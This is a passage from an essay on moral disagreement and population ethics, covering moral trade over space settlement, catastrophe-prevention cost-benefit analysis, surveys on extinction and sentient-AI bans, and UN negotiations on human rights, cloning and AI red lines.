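The unanimity rule leaves out the future of space, which matters most to both the total utilitarian and the suffering-focused thinker. They could try to bargain over it. In a 2015 paper, Ord introduced the term "moral trade" for exchanges that both parties think make the world better by their own moral standards. For instance, someone who worries about animals might give money to fight poverty if a friend who worries about poverty stops eating meat. Each gives up something she cares about less for something she cares about more. Tomasik has similarly argued that factions with different values should usually prefer compromise to a struggle that either might lose.

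Suppose the total utilitarian and the suffering-focused thinker each lead a political movement, and both assign a value of 0 to never settling space. The numbers below show how strongly each prefers one outcome to another, but they can't be compared between columns.

| Outcome | Total utilitarian | Suffering-focused thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement without restrictions | 100 | −100 |
| Settlement with strict safeguards against suffering | 90 | −5 |
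| No settlement | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards use a tenth of the resources and prevent 95% of the suffering. If each movement has an even chance of winning a political struggle and imposing its first choice, the total utilitarian expects 50 and the suffering-focused thinker expects −50. If they agree on safeguards instead, they get 90 and −5. Both are much better off, although the suffering-focused thinker would still prefer that nobody left Earth.

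If the supporters of settlement have a probability p of winning, they expect 100p without a deal and their opponents expect −100p. Both sides therefore prefer the deal whenever p is between 5% and 90%. Someone who thinks happiness never justifies extra suffering can still accept the deal, because without it she risks much more suffering.

Some trades need very little sacrifice. The total utilitarian could promise never to force anyone to have children, and the antinatalist could promise never to stop anyone from having them. Both would give up almost nothing, because universal voluntary childlessness is extremely unlikely and the antinatalist has little hope of imposing a ban on births.

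Ord recognised that in trades like these, each party has to trust that the other will do what she promised and that she would not have done it anyway. If the supporters of settlement were already planning to install the safeguards, for instance because mistreated settlers might rebel, the opponents would gain nothing by giving up their political campaign.

Bargaining also rewards threats. The total utilitarian's movement could announce that it would build colonies of miserable people unless its opponents dropped their demands. Its opponents would then expect a worse outcome without a deal, which would push them to accept worse terms. The parties could ignore such threats and ask what each movement would have done if bargaining had been impossible, but they would have to agree on the answer.

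Future settlers, animals on other planets and machines that do not exist yet would have the most at stake in the negotiation, but nobody can ask them whether 5% of the suffering is acceptable. The suffering-focused thinker speaks for some of their interests, but her bargaining strength depends on how many supporters she has on Earth.

### Truce or shared conviction

The ban on killing everyone comes closest to what Rawls meant by an overlapping consensus. Total utilitarians support it because of the future that would be lost, person-affecting thinkers because of the victims, and suffering-focused thinkers because killing people who want to live is wrong. None of them would drop the ban just because they became more powerful.

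The total utilitarian might drop the ban for a different reason, because adding up well-being can favour killing humans and replacing them with happier machines. Unless she also believes that people have a right not to be killed, her support depends on what technology makes possible. People who hold the other views should ask her about this before such machines exist.

The bargain over space is a modus vivendi. Suppose that after twenty years the supporters of settlement have a 95% chance of winning a political struggle. They would then expect 95 from fighting and only 90 from the deal, so they would have a reason to break it. If their chance fell to 3%, their opponents would expect −3 from fighting and −5 from the deal, so the opponents would have a reason to reconsider it.

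The parties could renegotiate instead of fighting. When the supporters have a 95% chance of winning, a deal with weaker safeguards might be worth 96 to them and −40 to their opponents. Both would prefer this to a struggle, which has an expected value of 95 for the supporters and −95 for the opponents. Renegotiating would keep the peace, but the opponents would lose most of what the original deal gave them. If the parties keep adjusting a bargain to the balance of power, it is neutral between them only to the extent that their power is equal.

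Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to break promises would keep the original deal. A total utilitarian who cares only about results would find this hard. If 100 on her scale stands for the 10^20 units of happiness in Gloor's astronomical paradise, the five points she could gain by breaking the deal are 5 × 10^18 units. The damage to her reputation on Earth could hardly outweigh that. A strict negative utilitarian would also find it hard to keep her word if breaking it could prevent enormous suffering. People who want lasting agreements may therefore do better to deal with opponents who believe in keeping promises than with those who care only about results.

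If the ships leave before the safeguards are in place, the supporters get what they want before they have kept their side of the deal. The opponents should therefore insist on building the safeguards into the ships and testing them before launch. Even then, the settlers would not have signed the deal, and their children might remove the safeguards.

Rawls thought a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus over time, as people who first accepted fair institutions out of necessity came to value them. The supporters of settlement might also come to value the safeguards, perhaps after seeing how quickly people abuse power in remote places. Their opponents could then worry less about the next shift in power. But this takes time, and a bargain about an irreversible act may not last long enough.

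### What governments could justify anyway

Democracies already have a way of deciding how much to spend on protecting their citizens' lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this method, without any claim about future generations, justifies far more spending against catastrophes than governments now provide. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

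They mostly rely on other people's estimates of the danger. Combining Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war gives a risk of at least 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, and the world has fewer than nine billion, so an average person's chance of dying in one is at least five ninths of the 1.85%. Americans therefore have about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

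Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to make nuclear war less likely, and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, this would save at least 181,500 American lives.

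US agencies estimate the monetary value of saving a life from how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or how much extra they must earn to accept a slightly higher one. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million per life, which makes those lives worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley cautiously assume that the government pays all the costs at once and that the benefits arrive only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, this reduces the benefits to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

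The weakest step is the assumption that the measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large number of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The measures would break even if they lowered the risk by about 0.06 points, but that would be impossible if the risk over a decade were only 0.05%. They think it would be reckless to put the risk of nuclear war this century below 1%, but even a 1% risk is only about 0.1% per decade, and the measures would have to remove most of that to break even if they didn't also reduce the other two dangers.

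Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics relies on fewer guesses. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics about as bad as Covid-19 have occurred roughly once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%. Cutting that risk by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect their pandemic measures to cost.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should base their policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than strong longtermism, which would treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important. A strong longtermist policy could justify paying scientists large salaries not to work on slightly risky technology, or cutting medical care and pensions to build sealed underground colonies. Most voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley also argue that the cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by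 almost as much. They would let people who care more about the distant future persuade others to pay for extra protection, such as refuges that help survivors rebuild.

A total utilitarian gets less from this than she wants but much more than she has now. A person-affecting thinker gets what she wants, since most of the benefits go to living people. A suffering-focused thinker may worry, as Pettigrew does, that efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one more likely. But she shares everyone's interest in not dying in a pandemic, which the calculation counts.

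Shulman and Thornley also want longtermists to commit to this kind of policy in politics. The commitment appeals to a total utilitarian mainly because voters are reluctant to accept the refuges and the cuts. If most voters came to share her view, those measures would become popular, and the person-affecting thinker would need some other protection. The method also rests on moral assumptions. It measures the value of safety by what people are willing to pay, so the same risk counts for less where people are poorer, and it leaves out the preferences of animals and possible machines.

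### When opposite views recommend the same climate policy

Economists have found another kind of agreement in a model of climate policy. In standard models, if future people will be richer, someone who cares a great deal about inequality between generations should let them pay for climate policy, while someone who cares little about it should act now. *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023) concludes that even a very small risk of catastrophe makes strict policies best for both.

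Méjean, Pottier and colleagues describe the calculation in detail in *When opposites attract*, an earlier version of the paper, from 2019. They compare 250 carbon budgets (total emissions between 2015 and 2250), ranging from 400 billion to 5,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The smallest budget would keep warming to about 1.5°C, and the largest would lead to more than 6°C. For each budget, a model of the economy and climate calculates how much people consume and how likely humanity is to die out each year.

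They vary two moral parameters. The first, η, measures aversion to inequality. Giving an extra dollar to someone who is twice as rich does half as much good if η is 1 and an eighth as much if η is 3. They try values from 1 to 4.5. The second, β, sets how much population size matters, from 0 for average utilitarians to 1 for total utilitarians. The chance of extinction in a year is

0.001 + b × (T − 1),

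where T is the warming in degrees Celsius (above 1°C) and b is the extra risk per degree. Nobody has data from which to estimate b, so they try values from one in ten million to one in ten.

If warming does not affect the risk of extinction, people with an η of 1.7 or more prefer budgets that lead to at least 3°C of warming. An extra extinction risk of only one in ten million per degree changes this. With η at 2.5 and β at 0.5, the best budget falls from 4,600 billion tonnes to 2,800 billion. Tight budgets are now best for people with an η close to 1 or above 3, as long as they give some weight to population size. People who care little about inequality want to preserve a large and mostly richer future population, while those who care a great deal about it especially want to prevent humanity from dying out early, after only a few relatively poor generations.

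At this low level of risk, average utilitarians no longer agree with the others. With η at 3, the best budget is 5,000 billion tonnes for an average utilitarian and less than 1,600 billion for a total utilitarian. Everyone in the model chooses the strictest budget only when the extra risk per degree is between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, keeping the world 3°C warmer for a century would give humanity about a 26% chance of dying out, compared with about 10% without the extra risk. Méjean and colleagues admit that many people would think extinction from climate change highly unlikely. The 2023 version instead treats the catastrophe as a sharp fall in population and consumption, which is easier to believe.

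The views that converge here are all forms of utilitarianism that give every generation equal weight. They don't include suffering-focused views or narrow person-affecting views, though the model suggests how someone with a person-affecting view might choose. If the extra risk is as high as one in ten per degree, the best budget becomes looser again, because future generations are so unlikely to exist that it makes sense to consume more now. Someone who never counted those generations would have the same reason to consume more at any level of risk, and her only reason to hold back would be the danger to herself and others already alive.

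## Evidence that people who disagree on values can agree on prohibitions

The three moral views imply some of the same prohibitions, but few people hold any of these views in pure form. Psychologists have asked members of the public how bad extinction would be, how much happiness makes up for suffering, and whether governments should ban sentient machines. Diplomats and activists have tried to write rules that people with opposed values would accept, and some have succeeded.

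### How bad people think extinction would be

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China whether human extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In each sample, 66 to 70% said bad, 7 to 9% said good, and 21 to 27% said neither.

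The people who said "neither" are hard to interpret. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone with great suffering, which a follower of Narveson would call terrible. Those who said "neither" may have felt resigned or thought poorly of humanity. Participants' strongest reasons for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. Only the pain is a reason on all three moral views.

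Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter means thinking that extinction is uniquely bad. The study tested Parfit's claim that most people would disagree with him about which difference is greater.

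Other participants each read one of four changed versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table shows the percentage who thought extinction uniquely bad.

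| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| Promised utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The samples contained 1,251, 855 and 196 people. Schubert and colleagues also questioned 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and 86% of them thought extinction was uniquely bad even without the promise of a utopia.

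On the basic question, most of the public therefore ranked the gaps as a person-affecting thinker would. But many people changed their answers when promised a utopia, which a person-affecting thinker should not do. Even then, about a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans still chose the first gap. The rest apparently already cared about the future, but either had not thought about it or had not expected it to be so good.

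The utopia version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some people may have changed their answer because they valued culture rather than future happiness. The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes differently, which was 17% of the British participants who answered the basic question.

The sterility version is closest to the childless pact, though nobody in it chooses to be childless. In it, humanity goes extinct without violence, so people can judge extinction separately from a violent end. This version doubled the share of British participants who thought extinction uniquely bad. It raised the American share by only ten points, which was not quite statistically significant.

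### Weighing happiness against suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments on how people judge whole populations, with 5,776 participants, nearly all American. Participants considered a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the others as if someone were torturing them. They said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each miserable one.

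A total utilitarian could give the same answer if she thought torture was about three times as intense as falling in love. In a later experiment, Caviola and colleagues therefore described mild experiences and told 278 participants that the good and bad ones were equally intense. The average answer fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50 or 51%, as a total utilitarian would. So the average combines many people who weigh happiness and suffering equally with others who give suffering much more weight.

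By either average, the future in which 99% of a settled universe is happy and 1% is miserable would be good. People who reject that future because they give suffering 100 times the weight of happiness are far from the typical participant.

Participants also disagreed with Narveson. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), they gave an average of 5.1 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.1 for adding an extremely unhappy one. Both averages are about one point from the midpoint, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad. They showed no sign of the Asymmetry, the view that only adding the unhappy person matters. An experiment with 369 other people had the same result, whether the world started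 empty or with ten billion people.

Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought both the happiness and the suffering in the child's life were relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought the suffering alone was relevant.

These results do not show that the public are total utilitarians. When Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between civilisations in which everyone was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Participants knew that the larger civilisations would have enough planets and resources, though some still worried about crowding. Someone with these preferences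 would see little benefit in filling a galaxy with happy people but great harm in filling it with miserable ones.

### Judging a world and creating it

In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether they would press a button to create a world, rather than how good that world would be. Participants then demanded a higher proportion of happy lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* gives the average as roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Even the future that is 99% happy falls just short of that ratio, so people applying it would refuse to create that future.

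The figure is weak evidence, because a few participants who name enormous numbers can greatly raise an average ratio, and Caviola and colleagues warn that the wording may explain part of the difference. Still, the figure fits the distinction between judging outcomes and prohibiting acts. Someone may think a world with a few miserable people is better than nothing and still not want to be responsible for their misery. If many people think this way, a ban on creating certain beings or settlements could have more support than their opinions about the resulting worlds would suggest.

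### Polls on banning sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to animals and machines, has asked Americans since 2021 whether they support a ban on developing sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 58% supported a ban in 2021, 62% in 2023, and 66% of a representative sample of 1,099 people in late 2024. Only 57% supported a ban when the same question was put to 1,510 people at that time on Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these differences did not reliably explain the gap.

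*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* gives a different figure for 2023, with 70% in favour of "a global ban on the development of sentience in AIs". Support was similar for bans on AI-enhanced humans (71%) and on robot-human hybrids (72%). The two figures for 2023 differ by eight points, as much as the whole rise between 2021 and 2024, so a change of a few points means little. However, a majority supported a ban in every sample.

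These percentages leave out people with no opinion and include those who agree only "somewhat". In the representative 2024 sample, 35% thought sentient machines were possible, 40% were unsure, and 17% thought they already existed. Many supporters of a ban must therefore doubt that anyone could build such machines, while others believe they already exist. They might all object to the text of an actual law.

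The poll could also have found a majority even if everyone who held one of the three views opposed the ban. With three equal camps, two unanimously in favour and one unanimously against, support would be 67%. An overlapping consensus requires support within each camp, but the pollsters did not sort people by moral view or ask for their reasons. People might support the ban to prevent machines from suffering or to protect human jobs.

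### What people would think after reflection

Schubert and colleagues warn that their participants' answers do not necessarily reflect well-considered views. In the British sample, people who did better on a short test of whether they check their first impressions were more likely to think extinction uniquely bad. The tendency was weaker in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's opinion. But they did not make anyone think more carefully, so people who do well on such tests may differ from others in some other way that explains the result.

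Caviola and colleagues offered participants a choice between a population of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable and a larger one with those same people plus another 1,000 who suffered almost as badly. Participants tended to prefer the larger population, apparently because people in it suffered less on average. But when they considered the general question, they said that adding unhappy people to a population was bad, even if it improved the average. Across the study as a whole, participants asked to deliberate gave the average less weight than those asked to answer from intuition.

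People can thus support a particular choice and reject the principle behind it a few minutes later. Coleman and colleagues found a similar inconsistency about priorities. When asked only about extinction, 63% of participants agreed that reducing the risk should be governments' very highest priority. But when a separate sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. A poll that asks only about a ban on sentient AI probably overstates support in the same way, because respondents don't have to say which medicines or jobs they would give up for it.

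In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for human extinction than people who had not considered the city, with a median of 9.5% instead of 20%. But they did not give extinction significantly higher priority when they had to divide resources between it and other problems.

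Even perfect data on what people think after an hour's reflection would not show where longer reflection leads. Philosophers have thought about these questions for decades and are still divided among all three views. Whether people will keep to a rule while they still disagree matters more for a prohibition, and past negotiations are better evidence of that.

### Human rights without agreed reasons

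In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked scholars and public figures around the world about the philosophical basis of rights. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to their replies. He recalled that someone had been astonished to see supporters of violently opposed ideologies agree on a list of rights. The supporters explained that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why".

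UNESCO's inquiry had little influence on the drafters, but they faced the same problem. Brazil proposed adding to the first article that human beings are created in the image of God. The Chinese delegate, P. C. Chang, objected that the declaration was also for people with other traditions, and Brazil withdrew the proposal. The delegates also removed the words "by nature", which some took to imply a particular theory of where rights come from. They kept the value word "dignity" without explaining it. The declaration is therefore not neutral in wording, but it comes close to neutrality in justification, because a Catholic, a Confucian and an atheist can each give their own account of dignity.

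The drafters dealt with a dispute about abortion in the same way. Chile and Lebanon wanted the right to life to begin at conception. The final text gives the right to "everyone", without saying when someone becomes a person.

On 10 December 1948, the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The abstaining states mostly objected to the declaration's contents, not to its lack of reasons for the rights. Saudi Arabia opposed the right to change one's religion, South Africa was building apartheid, and the Soviet Union and its allies wanted more about the duties of citizens and the role of the state. So leaving out the reasons helped states that already accepted the rights to agree, but could not persuade states that rejected them.

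The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had two advantages that a ban on irreversible acts would lack. It was not legally binding, so governments could vote for it without changing their laws. States did not adopt binding treaties on the same rights until 1966, and these took effect in 1976. Fewer governments also had to agree, because the United Nations had 58 members in 1948 and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule.

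Agreement without shared reasons also gives people little help with new cases. Someone who thinks dignity depends on the ability to reason will exclude an embryo from "everyone", while someone who thinks God gives each human a soul at conception will include it. Their agreement in 1948 did not commit them to the same answer when scientists learned to clone mammals.

### The cloning talks

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to prepare a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means implanting a cloned embryo in a womb to produce a baby. Almost no government defended the practice. Animal experiments suggested that most cloned pregnancies would fail and that many of the babies would be ill. Many people also thought that copying a person was an affront to human dignity.

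Scientists can also clone an embryo, take cells from it for medical research, and destroy it. Costa Rica, the United States and many other countries wanted the treaty to forbid this too, because they thought embryos had a right to life, or at least that nobody should create them for use as material. Belgium, Britain and others wanted to forbid only the cloning of babies and let each country decide about research.

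In November 2003, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the question of a treaty on human cloning for two years. The Assembly later shortened this to one year, but states still could not agree, and in 2004 they settled for a declaration instead. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Germany voted in favour and France against, although they had begun the process together. Britain, which had already licensed research on cloned embryos, said the research would continue.

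The cloning declaration's wording lets each side read it as it likes. A government that sees nothing wrong with embryo research can say that it is compatible with human dignity and therefore not covered. Similar vagueness helped in 1948, but the cloning declaration omits the one thing nearly everyone agreed on, a binding ban on cloning babies.

The diplomats could have described the act as "implanting a cloned embryo in a womb" without deciding what an embryo is. The phrase contains no value word, and doctors could check whether someone had implanted one. The countries that wanted a total ban rejected this solution because they did not think a treaty that left out research was neutral. A ban on implantation alone would have let a laboratory create any number of cloned embryos, as long as it never let one develop. If an embryo is a person, such a treaty lets laboratories create people on the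 condition that someone destroys them.

European governments had more success in 1998, when members of the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol let each country define "human being", and the Netherlands declared that the term covered only people who had been born. Countries that wanted to protect embryos could sign the same text and apply it more strictly at home. Supporters of a total ban at the United Nations had less reason to accept such an arrangement, because they thought they might get the total ban.

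### Paired guidelines for writers

In 2019, total utilitarians and suffering-focused thinkers tried a smaller bargain of this kind. Both groups belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Each group had reason to worry about the other's publications. Longtermist work might persuade readers that the future would be wonderful as long as humanity survived, and suffering-focused work might persuade them that survival was not worth protecting, or even that someone should prevent it.

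The two sides published their guidelines at the same time, with links between them. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) addressed longtermists. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed it, as did five organisations, including the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Effective Altruism Foundation, whose researchers worked on s-risks, wrote the companion text for suffering-focused authors.

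Beckstead asked longtermists to acknowledge that the future might contain terrible suffering even if humanity survives, and to avoid suggesting that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asked them to state assumptions that the other side rejects, such as that future lives will be good on average, and to mention ways to reduce astronomical suffering when the audience was suitable. If any of this conflicted with the truth, he wanted them to put the truth first.

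Suffering-focused writers committed to mentioning moral uncertainty and presenting some of the best arguments against their own position. Where appropriate, they would add that many people in the movement accepted those arguments.

One critic complained that the exchange was lopsided. In the critic's view, longtermists already had reasons to worry about a future full of suffering, so mentioning it required little of them, while the other side had to weaken the case for its own values. Beckstead asked his side to discuss the catastrophes that worried suffering-focused thinkers, but he did not ask them to present arguments for giving suffering more weight than happiness. The critic also suspected that the foundation had agreed to this in return for grants. The foundation replied that the requests in the two texts were fairly similar, that balanced arguments would persuade more people, and that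 most of the people it had consulted approved. It promised to review the arrangement at the end of the year.

The exchange is hard to judge as a moral trade because people on the suffering-focused side disagreed about whether it mattered more to spread their values or to get more people to work on preventing s-risks. The complaint seems fair if spreading their values mattered more, but otherwise that side may have got the better deal.

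Both sides, Beckstead and the foundation, also prohibited severe violence outright, even if someone claims that it would reduce existential risk or s-risk. Beckstead admits in his text that he does not know exactly how to characterise the wrongful acts or what makes them wrong, so he relies on "common sense ethics". The ban covers clear cases of severe violence that nearly everyone regards as wrong, and he uses illegality as a simple test. It therefore covers robbing a bank at gunpoint for charity, but not stealing a laptop, which involves no violence.

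This replaces a philosophical question with questions about public opinion and the law, which people with opposed theories can answer the same way. Public opinion is not neutral, though. Beckstead says the ban does not cover painful experiments on mice because most people do not regard them as wrong, but a suffering-focused thinker may consider those experiments worse than the bank robbery. That thinker can still accept the ban, because it neither requires her to approve of the experiments nor forbids anything she wants to do.

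### Red lines for AI

In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on acts that nobody may commit with AI, and on a way to enforce the agreement. The dangers they cited included engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, the manipulation of children, unemployment and violations of human rights.

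The organisers gave examples instead of a fixed list. Governments might forbid letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch, using AI for mass surveillance, or building systems that pretend to be human. They might also forbid systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission, or that people could not shut down.

A month later, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The accompanying text lists worries ranging from losing jobs and freedom to human extinction, and signatories did not have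 to share them all. Maritain's group also agreed without having to share reasons, but it gave no reasons at all.

Governments have agreed on narrower points:

- In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Since February 2025, the European Union has banned several uses of AI, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation.
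- In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which can prohibit anything.

The American government told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. Autonomous weapons have been harder to agree on than nuclear launches. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for further talks, with three against and 15 abstentions, but states still disagree about how much human control a weapon needs. Everyone can picture the person who has to order a nuclear launch. But when a soldier launches a missile that then chooses among several targets, governments will disagree about whether a human was in control.

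Most of the proposed red lines concern harm to people who already exist, so total utilitarians, suffering-focused thinkers and person-affecting thinkers all have reasons to support them. People can sign either call without deciding whether settling the galaxy would be a great achievement or whether machines can suffer.

### Describing the forbidden act

People can agree on a prohibition more easily if the forbidden act can be described without the concept they disagree about. "Letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon" and "robbing a bank at gunpoint" are descriptions of this kind. A ban on sentient AI is harder to agree on because the rule itself contains the word "sentient", and people disagree about which systems are sentient. Metzinger's moratorium has the same difficulty.

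A clear description of the banned act was not enough to secure agreement in the cloning talks, because one side believed that a partial ban would implicitly permit whatever it left out. A ban on space settlement could fail for the same reason. A temporary ban on "sending anything beyond the solar system that can reproduce there" is clearly described and may suit both sides for now. But if the treaty set an end date, a suffering-focused thinker might see it as permission to settle after that date.

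The guidelines for writers needed agreement among only a few organisations that already worked together, and authors could ignore advice they thought was wrong. But a ban on an irreversible act has to include everyone able to commit it. Only 84 of the UN's 191 members voted for the cloning declaration, and the countries most determined to continue research were not among them.

Suppose a treaty banned the creation of machines that scientists broadly agree are sentient. People who think many other machines may be suffering could object, as defenders of embryos did, that the treaty made building those other machines respectable. The drafters could add a clause saying that leaving something out of the treaty does not imply approval and that any country may pass stricter laws. But Belgium's proposal at the cloning talks also left each country free to forbid cloning for research, and supporters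 of a total ban still rejected it.
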